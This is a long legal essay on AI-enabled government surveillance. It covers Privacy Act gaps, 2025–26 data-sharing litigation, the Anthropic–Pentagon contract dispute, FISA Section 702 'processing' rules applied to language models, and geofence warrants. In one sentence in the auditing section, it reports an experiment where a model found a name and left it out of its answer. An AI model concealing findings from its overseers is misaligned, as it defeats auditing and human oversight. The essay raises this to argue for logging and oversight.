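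That scale works best when police have a suspect or a crime. For programs that collect or analyze everyone's data without suspicion, Slobogin relies more on legislatures. In *Panvasive Surveillance, Political Process Theory, and the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2014), he argued that a legislature representing the people affected must specifically authorize such a program and give the agency meaningful instructions, and that the agency must apply the program evenly. Applying it evenly matters because legislators have a reason to limit what officials do with a database when their own voters are in it, and most voters would be unaffected if police put all their cameras in one poor neighborhood.

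This is a good reason to make legislatures decide openly, but it also shows where they are least reliable. Noncitizens cannot vote in federal elections, so members of Congress have little to lose by approving software that analyzes only immigration files. Slobogin's theory gives courts more reason to step in when the people affected had no real voice, so it still depends on judges to protect the groups most likely to need it.

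### Kerr's limits on use

Orin Kerr, the critic of the mosaic theory, has proposed a limit on use that courts could impose without legislation. When agents have a warrant for a computer, they usually copy the whole drive, because the evidence could be in any file. In *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015), Kerr accepted that this is necessary but argued that agents should not be free to use files outside the warrant. He reasoned that holding the copy is a continuing seizure, and that using the unrelated files makes that seizure unreasonable.

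The case of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, shows the problem. In 2003 Army investigators copied his hard drives while looking into two of his clients. The government kept the copies, and in 2006 agents got a second warrant and searched them for evidence that Ganias himself had evaded taxes. A panel of the Second Circuit ruled for him in 2014. Two years later the full court upheld his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, and it did not decide whether they had violated the Fourth Amendment.

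Kerr's rule is attractive for AI because it regulates what officials do with data they already have. But it depends on a warrant that specifies which files the agents may use. The government gets the Ohio student's email under Section 702 without a warrant, and nobody writes one for tax returns or purchased location records. For that data, a statute would have to specify the allowed uses.

### What the Privacy Act forbids

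Congress passed a statute of this kind, the Privacy Act, in 1974, after Watergate, when many people feared that federal computers would combine everything the government knew about them. Under the act, an agency may not disclose a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. Agencies may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to their lawful work. They may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except in limited cases such as authorized law enforcement.

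Three exceptions to the consent rule matter most here. Employees may see records they need for their jobs. A law enforcement agency may send another agency a written request for particular records. And an agency may disclose records for a "routine use", which the act defines as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected them. The agency writes its own list of routine uses and publishes it in the Federal Register, with 30 days for public comment. Courts can find that a use is incompatible, but an agency that wants to share more data can usually start by publishing a broader notice.

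Congress added rules for computer matching in 1988. Before two agencies compare their records to check who qualifies for federal benefits, they must sign a written agreement, and a board in each agency must approve it. Officials must independently verify a match and give the person a chance to contest it before cutting off any payments. These rules are useful protections against the mistaken matches that software makes. But they do not cover every comparison, and Congress exempted some matches for criminal investigations and foreign counterintelligence.

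The act also has a gap that resembles the problem with U.S.-person queries. Most of its protections apply only to a "system of records", meaning a group of records from which the agency retrieves information by name, number or another personal identifier. An analyst who asks software for "people who seem to be seriously ill" has not entered a name or other identifier. If the agency never looked people up by identifier in that database, it could argue that the act's main rules do not apply. The act also protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents.

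Even people the Privacy Act protects may get little from a lawsuit. In the early 2000s, investigators compared a list of about 45,000 pilots with Social Security's disability files and found that one of them, Stanmore Cooper, had hidden his HIV infection from aviation authorities. A trial judge found that the agencies had violated the Act by sharing his records. But in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court held that he could not recover damages for emotional distress, which is often the main harm from a disclosed illness.

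### Merging tax, benefit and immigration records

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team the administration had placed in many agencies, were already seeking access to large databases. Unions, states and advocacy groups sued, but the Privacy Act did little to restrict access.

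In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records. She thought the government had probably violated the act because it had not shown why DOGE needed so much personal information. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE have access while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In August the Fourth Circuit threw out a similar order that covered the Treasury, the Education Department and the government's personnel office. It doubted that the plaintiffs could sue, and it accepted that people sent to modernize an agency's computer systems might need broad access to them. If courts read "need" that generously, an agency could use the same argument to justify giving a language model all its files.

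A separate statute gives tax records stronger protection, allowing disclosure only for listed purposes and on detailed conditions. In 2025 the IRS agreed to help immigration authorities find people under criminal investigation. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in February 2026. After the agreement, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000. But in November 2025 another judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked further sharing of this kind. She found that the IRS had not made sure ICE met the statute's conditions, including the requirement that its request give an address for each taxpayer.

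The states' challenge to the sharing of Medicaid records has so far succeeded only in part. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred the health department from giving immigration authorities the Medicaid data of people in the states that had sued. In December he ruled that, starting in January 2026, the department could share basic details such as addresses and dates of birth, but not more sensitive health information.

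The tax case is the best evidence for the statutory view, because the statute's conditions were specific enough for a judge to check one by one. The Privacy Act's terms "need" and "compatible" leave much more to the agency. But even the tax statute concerns disclosure. Once an agency lawfully has an address, neither the tax statute's conditions on the request nor the Privacy Act does much to limit what software may infer from it.

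### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

While Congress left that gap open, the AI company Anthropic tried to fill part of it by contract. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's Claude models under a special usage policy. The policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

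In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defense contracts, or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

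A spokesman said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. If that fully described the department's position, the restriction would have constrained it very little.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about what is illegal. In a statement that Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes, he wrote that where such surveillance is lawful, it is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the example of street cameras in a court declaration. Nobody expects much privacy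 from one camera, but AI could analyze footage from millions of them and follow a whole population in real time.

Amodei was largely right about the law in February 2026, and *Chatrie* has not settled whether agencies may buy such records. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes therefore gives little protection where the law sets no limit.

Anthropic's limit was also narrower than it may sound. Scott cites a New Yorker story suggesting that the company was willing to let Claude analyze Section 702 data. That would have made the Ohio student's email available to the model.

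On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two statutes and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

### OpenAI's contract

By March 2 OpenAI had a contract to put its models on the department's classified systems. According to Just Security, the contract bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also agreed that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data it has bought.

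The clause on purchased data matters because it addresses Amodei's main example and may forbid things that current law allows. But other wording makes the protection less certain. Another clause bans only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, which suggests that some constrained monitoring is acceptable. A third lets the department use the system for domestic law enforcement where the law permits. Just Security asks what "unconstrained" and "intentionally" mean, and the contract language it quotes does not define them.

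In the leak investigation, tracking the budget officer's phone to see whether she met the reporter would be deliberate. But if the model also inferred that she was ill or Muslim, the department could say it had not intended to learn either.

### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing the administration. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into systems already in use and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models.

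In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought a company could be a supply chain risk without any hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about sabotage and deception, and that under the majority's reading a contractor could become a risk just by being willing and able to enforce its contract. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling will make companies less free to negotiate terms.

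Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California dispute was still before the Ninth Circuit in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

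Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not limit what the government does with Americans' data. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other options. Eight companies signed up in May. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can later change it without asking the people whose data the government holds.

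Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to contract limits for another reason. He thinks a company may refuse the government's business, but the military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. This objection to letting companies decide is reasonable, but it gives Congress more reason to decide which uses are lawful. A contract can still be a useful stopgap. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), lawmakers have proposed to stop the government from blacklisting domestic companies for declining its terms, which would at least make it safer for companies to ask for limits.

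### Legislatures act late

Critics of the statutory view can point out that Congress has had decades to write these rules, yet the main federal law on police access to stored electronic data dates from 1986. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* notes that the administration's March 2026 recommendations for AI legislation never mention the Fourth Amendment. The recommendations would have Congress override state AI laws without setting federal limits on how police use AI, so states that acted sooner could lose some of their rules.

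The Policing Project replies in its brief that courts can make legislatures act. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state eavesdropping law because it did not require enough detail about the crime or the conversations. Congress passed the federal wiretap statute the next year. *Jones* and *Carpenter* led to nothing comparable, and the Policing Project suggests this was because the Court applied the ordinary warrant rule and left less for Congress to do. Germany's Constitutional Court has also pushed legislatures to write limits on police data analysis.

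One American success and two failures are not much evidence, and Congress may have been more willing to legislate in 1968 for other reasons. But the reply does show that we need not choose between courts and legislatures. If judges ruled that bulk analysis is a search and that only a detailed statute can justify it without a warrant, agencies would have a strong reason to ask Congress for such a statute. Agencies would lose nothing by waiting if judges ruled that it is not a search, because they could continue without a statute.

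A statute passed late may also be out of date when the next tool arrives, as the Privacy Act's definition of a system of records shows. Legislators could reduce this risk by regulating results instead of methods. A ban on inferring someone's religion from purchased data would apply to keyword searches, language models and whatever replaces them.

### Use is hard to audit

A company that receives a police demand for data can object, but when an analyst misuses data the agency already has, there may be no outside witness. One police chief used license-plate cameras to track his former girlfriend 228 times. Anthropic likewise could not see how the Defense Department used Claude under their contract, or stop it from breaking the policy.

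The Social Security case is more worrying because a court was already involved. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the trial court that some of its earlier statements had been wrong. DOGE staff had used an outside server that Social Security had not approved for its data, and the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there. Because officials did not know where the data had gone, a rule against sharing it was little help to them.

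The Policing Project would require detailed logs and periodic audits. Software could make this easier in one respect, because it can record every file a model opens and every question an analyst asks, while nobody can record an analyst's thoughts. The logs would have to include the model's intermediate steps, because a model can find a name and leave it out of its answer, as happened in Wen and Li's experiment.

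Auditors would also need to work outside the agency, with the power to inspect the system itself. Even then, they could not catch every misuse. If an analyst learns from a profile that the budget officer is ill and her supervisor later passes her over for promotion, the log would record that someone opened the profile but not why she was passed over. For inferences this sensitive and easy to misuse, a ban on producing them is easier to enforce than a rule about how officials may use them.

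## Whether analysis by a machine counts before a person sees the result

A judge applying a warrant rule has to decide when a search took place, while a legislature that bans an inference does not. Suppose software reads every message in the Section 702 store, ranks the people who wrote them, and shows an analyst ten emails, one of them from the Ohio student. If the government searched everyone when the software read the messages, no judge could find probable cause to approve the system. If it searched only ten people, when the analyst opened their emails, a warrant rule would apply only to that last step, after the software had read all the messages and ranked the people who wrote them.

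### Processing and querying

The FISA Court has given something close to the second answer. The statute defines a query as using one or more terms to retrieve stored messages, or data about them. In 2023 the NSA rewrote its rules so that "processing" no longer counts as a query. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, processing includes turning raw data into an intelligible form and "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize such information".

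An action doesn't count as processing under the definition if it "presents information for human inspection". It also doesn't count if software produces information without anyone looking and "makes affirmative use" of it to investigate, analyze intelligence or prevent something.

ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* gives labeling and indexing as examples of processing and points out that analysts often cannot search the data until software has done this. Nobody can search a recorded phone call for a word until a person or software has transcribed it.

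The statute has no exception for processing, but the court approved the NSA's change in April 2023. It treated a query as a single action that runs from the search terms to the retrieved messages, with retrieval at its core. Software that only puts messages into "queryable forms" retrieves nothing, so on this reasoning it does not query them. The court also found the change reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. It thought processing intruded less than human review, might even protect people's privacy, and served a strong interest in foreign intelligence.

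The NSA system that builds smaller data sets passed for similar reasons. Analysts still had to submit an ordinary query to see anything in the smaller sets, which were also less likely to contain information about Americans.

In April 2024 Judge Anthony Trenga applied this reasoning to a CIA tool that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. The tool is meant "to help CIA personnel review large volumes of information efficiently", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2024-A and Its Predecessor Certifications*. The court held that the tool's own work was not a query, because the tool returns nothing until an analyst submits one. The public version of the opinion omits the details of what the tool does.

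The CIA's rules, unlike the NSA's, did not define processing. The court approved the tool anyway because it worked like the NSA's processing. That suggests the court now reads the distinction into the statute, so an agency may not need to write it into its rules before relying on it.

### The no-fly list

The court wrote that automated analysis "could, without human inspection, significantly disadvantage U.S. persons". Its example was an algorithm that analyzes private messages and adds an American to the no-fly list, so the person cannot board a plane even though no official has read the messages. The NSA's second exception covers this case, because putting someone on a list is an affirmative use.

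Some of the court's reasoning goes further. According to *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, the court located the privacy concern in the inspection or analysis of retrieved messages, and thought it made no difference whether a person or an algorithm did it. The court could still call processing minimally intrusive because, in its view, processing software does not review the messages itself. That is a fair description of an indexing program, but not of a language model that analyzes the student's email and outputs "probably helping to obtain parts".

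The NSA's definition is also hard to apply to such a model. Ranking everyone in the store by how likely they are to be helping the engineer looks like processing, because it "labels" and "organizes" messages. But it is also intelligence analysis, and the second exception applies if the software makes affirmative use of the result. Automatically sending the top names to another agency would surely be affirmative use. Keeping the ranking in the database until an analyst asks for it probably would not be, although the public rulings do not settle the point. Just Security notes that if the court has considered AI in this program more directly, its analysis is still classified.

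### Kerr's focus on the filter

Orin Kerr reaches a similar position about digital searches in general in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), which *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* summarizes. He reads the Supreme Court's cases to mean that a search happens only when information is "exposed to human observation". In his view, a court should consider the whole chain, from the query through the scan to the output, and focus on the facts the filter reveals.

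Suppose an analyst searches hundreds of millions of messages for one phone number and gets two messages back. Under Kerr's approach, the court would ask what the analyst learned from those two messages. The size of the database would matter much less, because nobody learned anything from most of the messages the computer searched.

Kerr counts facts that a result reveals implicitly as well as explicitly. If a search for the student's name finds nothing, the analyst still learns that the student has probably not written to any of the targets.

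In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court reasoned that a drug-sniffing dog does not violate a reasonable expectation of privacy because it alerts only to drugs. Similarly, a filter that can detect only one thing, such as a known terrorist's phone number, exposes little about anyone else. A language model, however, can answer almost any question about the messages it reads, including questions about the writers' health or religion.

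Kerr leaves AI queries out of his analysis because the technology is a black box, which makes sense on his own terms. A keyword search that returns an email reveals that the email contains the word, but when a model flags an email as suspicious, nobody may be able to say which features led to the flag. A judge therefore cannot easily list the facts that the filter revealed. But the exclusion means that his approach does not cover the tools that agencies are now adopting.

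### Human observability

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes a test called human observability. A court would ask whether an automated system makes protected information observable outside the system. "Observable" covers anything people can perceive or interact with, so a no-fly listing based on someone's messages counts even if nobody has read them. Information that stays inside the system does not count, however much the software has processed it.

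The test only identifies which steps a court should examine. A step that makes information observable can still be reasonable, as when an analyst with a good reason runs a proper query. The test partly avoids Kerr's difficulty, since a judge can see that a model produced an answer without knowing how the model reached it. The judge would still need some idea of what the answer reveals to decide whether producing it was reasonable.

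Most legal scholarship supports the premise that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by itself. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, argued in 2005 that only people can. Matthew Tokson wrote in 2011 that privacy violations all expose us to another person, "an observer capable of judging us and imposing social sanctions". That was a good reason to exempt the software of 2011, but it is a weaker reason to exempt a model that can estimate whether a student is disloyal and, if the agency connects it to other systems, put the student on a watch list. A test based on human observation would cover the watch list but not the estimate.

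Emily Berman, another scholar the Texas note cites, thinks government action becomes a problem when it "singles out an individual for scrutiny". A ranking arguably singles out the student as soon as the student reaches the top. But if the agency deletes the ranking before anyone sees or uses it, it is hard to say what the student has lost.

According to the note, AI also probably cannot run Section 702 queries by itself, because someone must justify each query before seeing the data, and current systems probably cannot do that without looking at the data first. This seems too confident. If a foreign intelligence service sent a tip about the student, a model could write a plausible reason from the tip alone. The rules may still require a person to approve the query, but the limits of the technology do not guarantee that the person will review it before approving it.

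### The case for counting the model's reading

Faiza Patel, who gave the example of the protest organizer in Just Security, uses it to argue more broadly that a model can get around the limits on reaching particular Americans "by accessing all Americans' information".

In *Why Bother “Querying” FISA Databases When You Can “Prompt” Instead?* (2026), Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, urges Congress to treat each ingestion of an American's messages by a government language model as a query. This would apply to both public reporting and any warrant requirement, and each ingestion would also be a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The group describes an agent asking for every message with a better than 50% chance of containing evidence about terrorism, and asks what would stop the agent from choosing 1%. It also asks whether the model's answer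 could then serve as probable cause for an FBI investigation, when the government arguably needed probable cause before the model read the messages.

The best argument for this proposal is that a model can judge a person's messages without an analyst reading them. When an analyst had to read the student's email to judge it, a rule about opening emails also controlled the judging. Now a model can read everything the student wrote, compare it with other people's messages, and show the analyst one line: "likely helper, 80%". Under human observability, the analyst has seen only that line, but it is a conclusion about the student drawn from all those messages. It could do more damage than the email itself, which is mostly about a job.

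Patel's examples also show that background processing by software can affect people. Agencies normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, but a senior official can keep it longer for an intelligence reason. A model could write such reasons for far more messages than the official could properly check. The student's email might then be kept indefinitely because of a label a model attached. The FISA Court thought processing might protect privacy. It would if the software deleted irrelevant messages sooner, but the same software can also be set to keep more of them.

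Masking has a similar weakness. A model that reads several reports together may be able to identify "named U.S. person #1" without the formal request that an agency would normally record.

Counting every ingestion would go too far, though. If the NSA used a language model to translate the engineer's mail or build a semantic index, the model would ingest the student's email too. Requiring a warrant for each ingestion would in practice ban language models from the store, since no judge could find probable cause against every American in it. If the agency only had to report ingestions, the total would be so large that Congress could learn little from it. The agency would also need to know which messages belonged to Americans before the model read them, and the agencies have never produced a reliable estimate of how many such messages they hold.

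The proposal also depends on the type of software, since a program that used no language model could pick out the same email without triggering the rule. A better rule would count the machine's work when it produces a conclusion about a particular person, such as a score, a label or a summary. That would exclude translation and ordinary indexing but cover the line about the "likely helper", even if no analyst had opened it yet.

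### Four cases

The two tests give different results in four common situations. The right-hand column assumes that the software is a language model.

| What happens | Human observability | Each ingestion is a query |
|---|---|---|
| Software indexes the student's email with all the others | No search yet | A query for every American's message it reads |
| An analyst searches for the student's name | A search of the student when the result appears | The same, plus the model's earlier reading of everyone's messages |
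| An analyst asks who is helping the engineer | A search of the people the answer reveals something about | A search of every American whose messages the model read |
| Software alerts an analyst to the student's email | A search of the student when the alert appears | A search of every American whose messages the model scanned, even if it sends no alert |

The tests differ most on indexing. Human observability gives the better answer for a plain index, because the government learns nothing about the student from an index that nobody consults. It does less well if the software also labels each email "possible helper". The NSA's definition of processing mentions labeling, and under human observability the label has no legal significance until the system outputs it.

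Supporters of either test would count the named search. They disagree only about whether the government had already searched the student, and everyone else, when the model first read the messages.

With the open-ended prompt, both sides accept that the government searched someone, but they disagree about whom. If the model reports that 12 of the engineer's 400 correspondents seem to be helping, human observability clearly covers those 12. But the analyst has also learned that the model did not flag the other 388. If implicit facts count, as Kerr thinks they should, a test based on exposure can cover more people than those named in the answer. It would still leave out everyone in the data store who never wrote to the engineer.

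The alert is the hardest case under the present rules because nobody asks a question. It shows information to a person, so it cannot be processing. On the court's reasoning, it would be an automated query and would need a reason in advance. An analyst could easily write that reason for an alert about new messages between the engineer and a known parts dealer. An instruction to report anything suspicious in the whole store would be much harder to justify, because nobody could give specific facts about the people it might identify.

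An automated search can still be a query, as one existing program shows. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the NSA vets foreigners who want to enter the United States by first "automatically" drawing on Section 702 information. The NSA's rules treat this vetting as a limited form of querying, but exempt it from the usual requirement that a query be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

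### Doing the analysis in advance

An agency can change how the rules apply to a ranking by changing when the software produces it. If an analyst asks who is helping the engineer and the model then ranks everyone, the ranking is part of the query, because the court treats everything from the request to the result as one action. If the model instead ranks everyone overnight and stores the scores, that work may count as processing. Only the analyst's request the next morning for the ten highest scores would then have to meet the querying rules, even though the student appears on the same list either way.

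The CIA tool also processes messages before anyone searches them, although the public version of the opinion does not reveal whether the tool scores people. The court's approval made sense if the tool only prepares messages for searching. If it draws conclusions about people as the messages arrive, most of the intrusion happens at a stage that the court considers minor.

A court could address this without adopting Restore the Fourth's proposal. It could accept that the search happens when the result reaches a person, but consider all the earlier analysis when deciding how intrusive the search was. Kerr's idea of judging the whole chain suggests a similar approach. The court would then treat the analyst's request for ten scores as a request for ten conclusions, each based on everything the model had processed about someone.

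The agency would still have to tell the court what the software does. The FBI has failed to do this, and other agencies may have too. The Brennan Center says the NSA and CIA reportedly use tools similar to the FBI's filters.

### What the agency must record

A prompt that retrieves messages is still a query under the court's reasoning. Restore the Fourth therefore overstates the law when it warns that an agent could avoid the logging rules by typing a prompt instead of a search term.

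The warning is more accurate about records of searches for Americans. The statute requires agencies to record "each United States person query term used for a query", in the words of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. That duty depends on whether the prompt contains such a term. Under the CIA's querying rules (2021), a term can be any information reasonably likely to identify one or more specific Americans, not just a name. Deciding whether it qualifies may take "a case-by-case assessment by a trained intelligence professional". The phrase "the Ohio student who writes to the engineer" might therefore qualify, but "people who helped the engineer" probably would not, even if the student is the only person in the answer.

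As Patel points out, the model may also generate its own search terms. For example, it might read the engineer's mail, find the student's name and search for it. If inspection by an algorithm counts the same as inspection by a person, the agency should record the name and get whatever approval an analyst would have needed. Waiting for that approval would slow the software down. The public documents do not show whether any agency's software waits for approval in this way.

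A proper audit would require a record of the prompt, the model's answer and the messages the model used. An auditor can usually repeat a keyword search and see roughly what the analyst saw, but Patel notes that a model may give materially different answers to the same question.

None of these definitions applies to the large amount of data agencies collect overseas under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that allows some bulk collection without a specific target. In one program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. Executive branch officials write the rules for this data, and no court reviews them. FBI agents who search it for Americans have no specific querying rules, only a general requirement to have a "valid purpose" and obey the law. An agency could run a language model over all of it without having to persuade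 a judge that the model was only processing the data.

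## Whether a warrant can authorize a search for an unknown person

If courts decided that asking a model to find people in a dataset who fit a description was a search, an agency would have to apply for a warrant before it knew whom it was looking for. Police already do something similar with reverse warrants, which require a company to find the users who match a place and time or a search term. Judges disagree about whether these warrants are valid, and their reasons are the best available guide to what a warrant for an AI search would have to contain.

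### How Google answered geofence warrants

The police in *Chatrie* used a geofence warrant, a reverse warrant that draws a virtual boundary around a crime scene. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that by 2021 they made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States.

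Google and law enforcement officials worked out a three-step procedure:

1. Google searches its location database and gives police an anonymous list of the devices that were inside the boundary during the stated period. Each entry has coordinates, a time and an estimate of how accurate the reading is.
2. Police pick the devices that interest them. Google supplies more of those devices' movements, usually over a longer period and outside the boundary as well as inside it.
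3. Police pick again, and Google supplies names, email addresses and phone numbers.

For the first step, Google had to check every account with Location History turned on. It estimated that there were 592 million such accounts in October 2018. In *Chatrie*, it found 19 users, or roughly one in every 31 million accounts.

Police were not always required to go back to a judge between steps. In one case, federal postal inspectors used a single warrant for all three steps, while a county detective in Minnesota got a second warrant before asking Google for names.

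### Smith, Seymour and Kurtz

After someone robbed a postal worker in Mississippi, investigators obtained a geofence warrant covering one hour and about 24 acres. The resulting convictions reached the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Smith*, where the court, in an opinion by Judge King (2024), held that geofence warrants, "at least as described herein", are unconstitutional. The court accepted that the results might be narrow, but Google had to search all 592 million accounts to get them, when the police had "no idea who they are looking for". The court concluded that this made the warrant a general warrant, but it still allowed the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

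In *United States v. Sealed*, the court applied the reasoning in *Smith* to tower dumps and refused to issue warrants the FBI wanted for investigating crimes it attributed to a violent street gang. The court read *Smith* as a ban on all geofence warrants, although King had added a qualification. A judge who took the same view of AI would never approve a search for whoever fits a description, because the model has to read everyone's records to find out who does.

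Colorado's Supreme Court took a different approach in *People v. Seymour* (2023), a fatal arson case in which police asked Google who had searched for the address of the fire in the two weeks before it. Google answers this kind of keyword warrant by checking billions of search records for the text. It returns exact matches and longer queries that contain the text, such as "who lives at 123 Main Street". Searches from five IP addresses matched. The defendant argued that the warrant was too broad because it covered Google's entire database. The court replied that the test is reasonableness, and that the size of the database mattered much less once the search terms had filtered out nearly everyone in it.

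In the Pennsylvania case *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, police investigating a rape and kidnapping asked Google who had looked up the victim's address during the week of the crime. Because the opinion found no privacy interest in ordinary web searches, it did not address Kurtz's argument that the police had no probable cause specific to him. An agency could rely on this view to search for anyone who fits a description, however loose, as often as it liked, without a judge reviewing its queries.

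Of these approaches, Colorado's is the most useful for AI because it focuses on the filter. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government in *Chatrie* and urged the justices to reject *Smith*. He argued that a scan searches only what it reveals, and he also relied on older cases in which the police could not say exactly what they would find. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed a warrant to search a college newspaper's office for photographs that would identify protesters. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), the government argued that no warrant could describe where a radio beeper would go, because that was what agents wanted to learn. The Court said agents could instead describe the object that would carry the beeper, their reasons for using it and how long they would track it.

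Kerr argues more broadly that when courts extend the Fourth Amendment to a new method, they should leave some way to get a warrant for it. He would require a geofence warrant to have tight limits on time and area, and he thought the first step of the warrant in *Chatrie* met that standard.

He seems right about *Smith*, because a constitutional rule should not depend on how a company organizes its records. If Google had organized them by place instead of by user, it might have had to search only the records from around the robbery to answer the same request, and the police would have learned the same things.

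### A warrant that described a ChatGPT user

A federal warrant from September 2025 is a good test of the rule in *Smith*. In a child exploitation investigation, agents knew a suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover investigator about some exchanges with ChatGPT that were unrelated to the crime. In one, he had asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

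Prosecutors obtained a warrant that described an unidentified ChatGPT user by a prompt he had entered around April 18, 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. The warrant required OpenAI to hand over the user's name, login details, session histories and internet addresses for that month. The Congressional Research Service, which describes the case, had found no binding federal ruling on such warrants as of May 2026.

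The warrant sought an unnamed person in OpenAI's records, but it described him more exactly than a geofence would. The agents already had a suspect and lacked only his name. Hardly anyone else would have typed the same question at about the same time and received the same reply. The warrant might still fail under *Smith* because OpenAI presumably had to look through many other people's prompts to find his, but that would be a poor reason to refuse it.

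### What the Supreme Court sent back

The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that the police conducted a search, but left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant had probable cause and enough particularity at each of its three steps. Chatrie argues that the first step was a general warrant and that the other two let the police decide whom to investigate. The government says it had probable cause to believe that Google's database contained information that would help solve the robbery.

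The government's formulation fits the usual test for probable cause, but it becomes very easy to satisfy as the database grows. The tax and benefit records of 10 million people almost certainly contain evidence of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Geofencing Case Shows Surveillance Tech Should Be Closely Tracked* makes the related objection that probable cause about a place supports the first step at most, and gives police no basis for singling out particular people afterwards.

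Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled at least the second and third steps unconstitutional. The warrant stated only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing it with what they knew about the crime. It did not require them to narrow the list and set no criteria for doing so. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users, and limited the request to nine only because Google insisted. Three of those nine people had traveled to or from sensitive places, including homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson thought a judge should have decided whether there was probable cause for each further intrusion.

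Her account is especially relevant to data the government already holds. Google could refuse to hand over everything because it had the records and the police did not. When an agency searches its own database, nobody outside the agency can insist on a shorter list.

The Fourth Circuit had set the case for argument by October 20, 2026, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026), but it had not announced a decision. Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the court to find the warrant too broad. When the full court considered the case in 2025, most of the judges who thought the police had conducted a search also thought the warrant was defective, but most of them would have admitted the evidence anyway on grounds of good faith.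 The court could admit the evidence on those grounds and leave the validity of reverse warrants undecided.

### Why an inference is harder to describe than a location

Even if the Fourth Circuit upholds the first step, its ruling would offer little guidance on a warrant to find "people likely to commit fraud". The geofence in *Chatrie* was based on the place and time of a known crime, the robbery of a particular credit union at about 4:50 one afternoon. A judge could see why the boundary was there, and anyone could check whether a set of coordinates fell inside it.

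The fraud request specifies no place or date, and perhaps no crime, since the people it describes may not have done anything yet. A prediction about someone's future does not show that a search would find evidence of a crime.

The request also relies on the model's criteria for who is likely to commit fraud. The model might give weight to late tax returns, frequent changes of address or a cousin's conviction, and another model could produce a different list. Framers who objected to general warrants worried about officials choosing their own targets. Here the software selects the targets, and the officials and the judge may not know how. Jackson complained that the *Chatrie* warrant set no criteria. A model applies some criteria, but nobody wrote them down, and it may be impossible to work out what they are.

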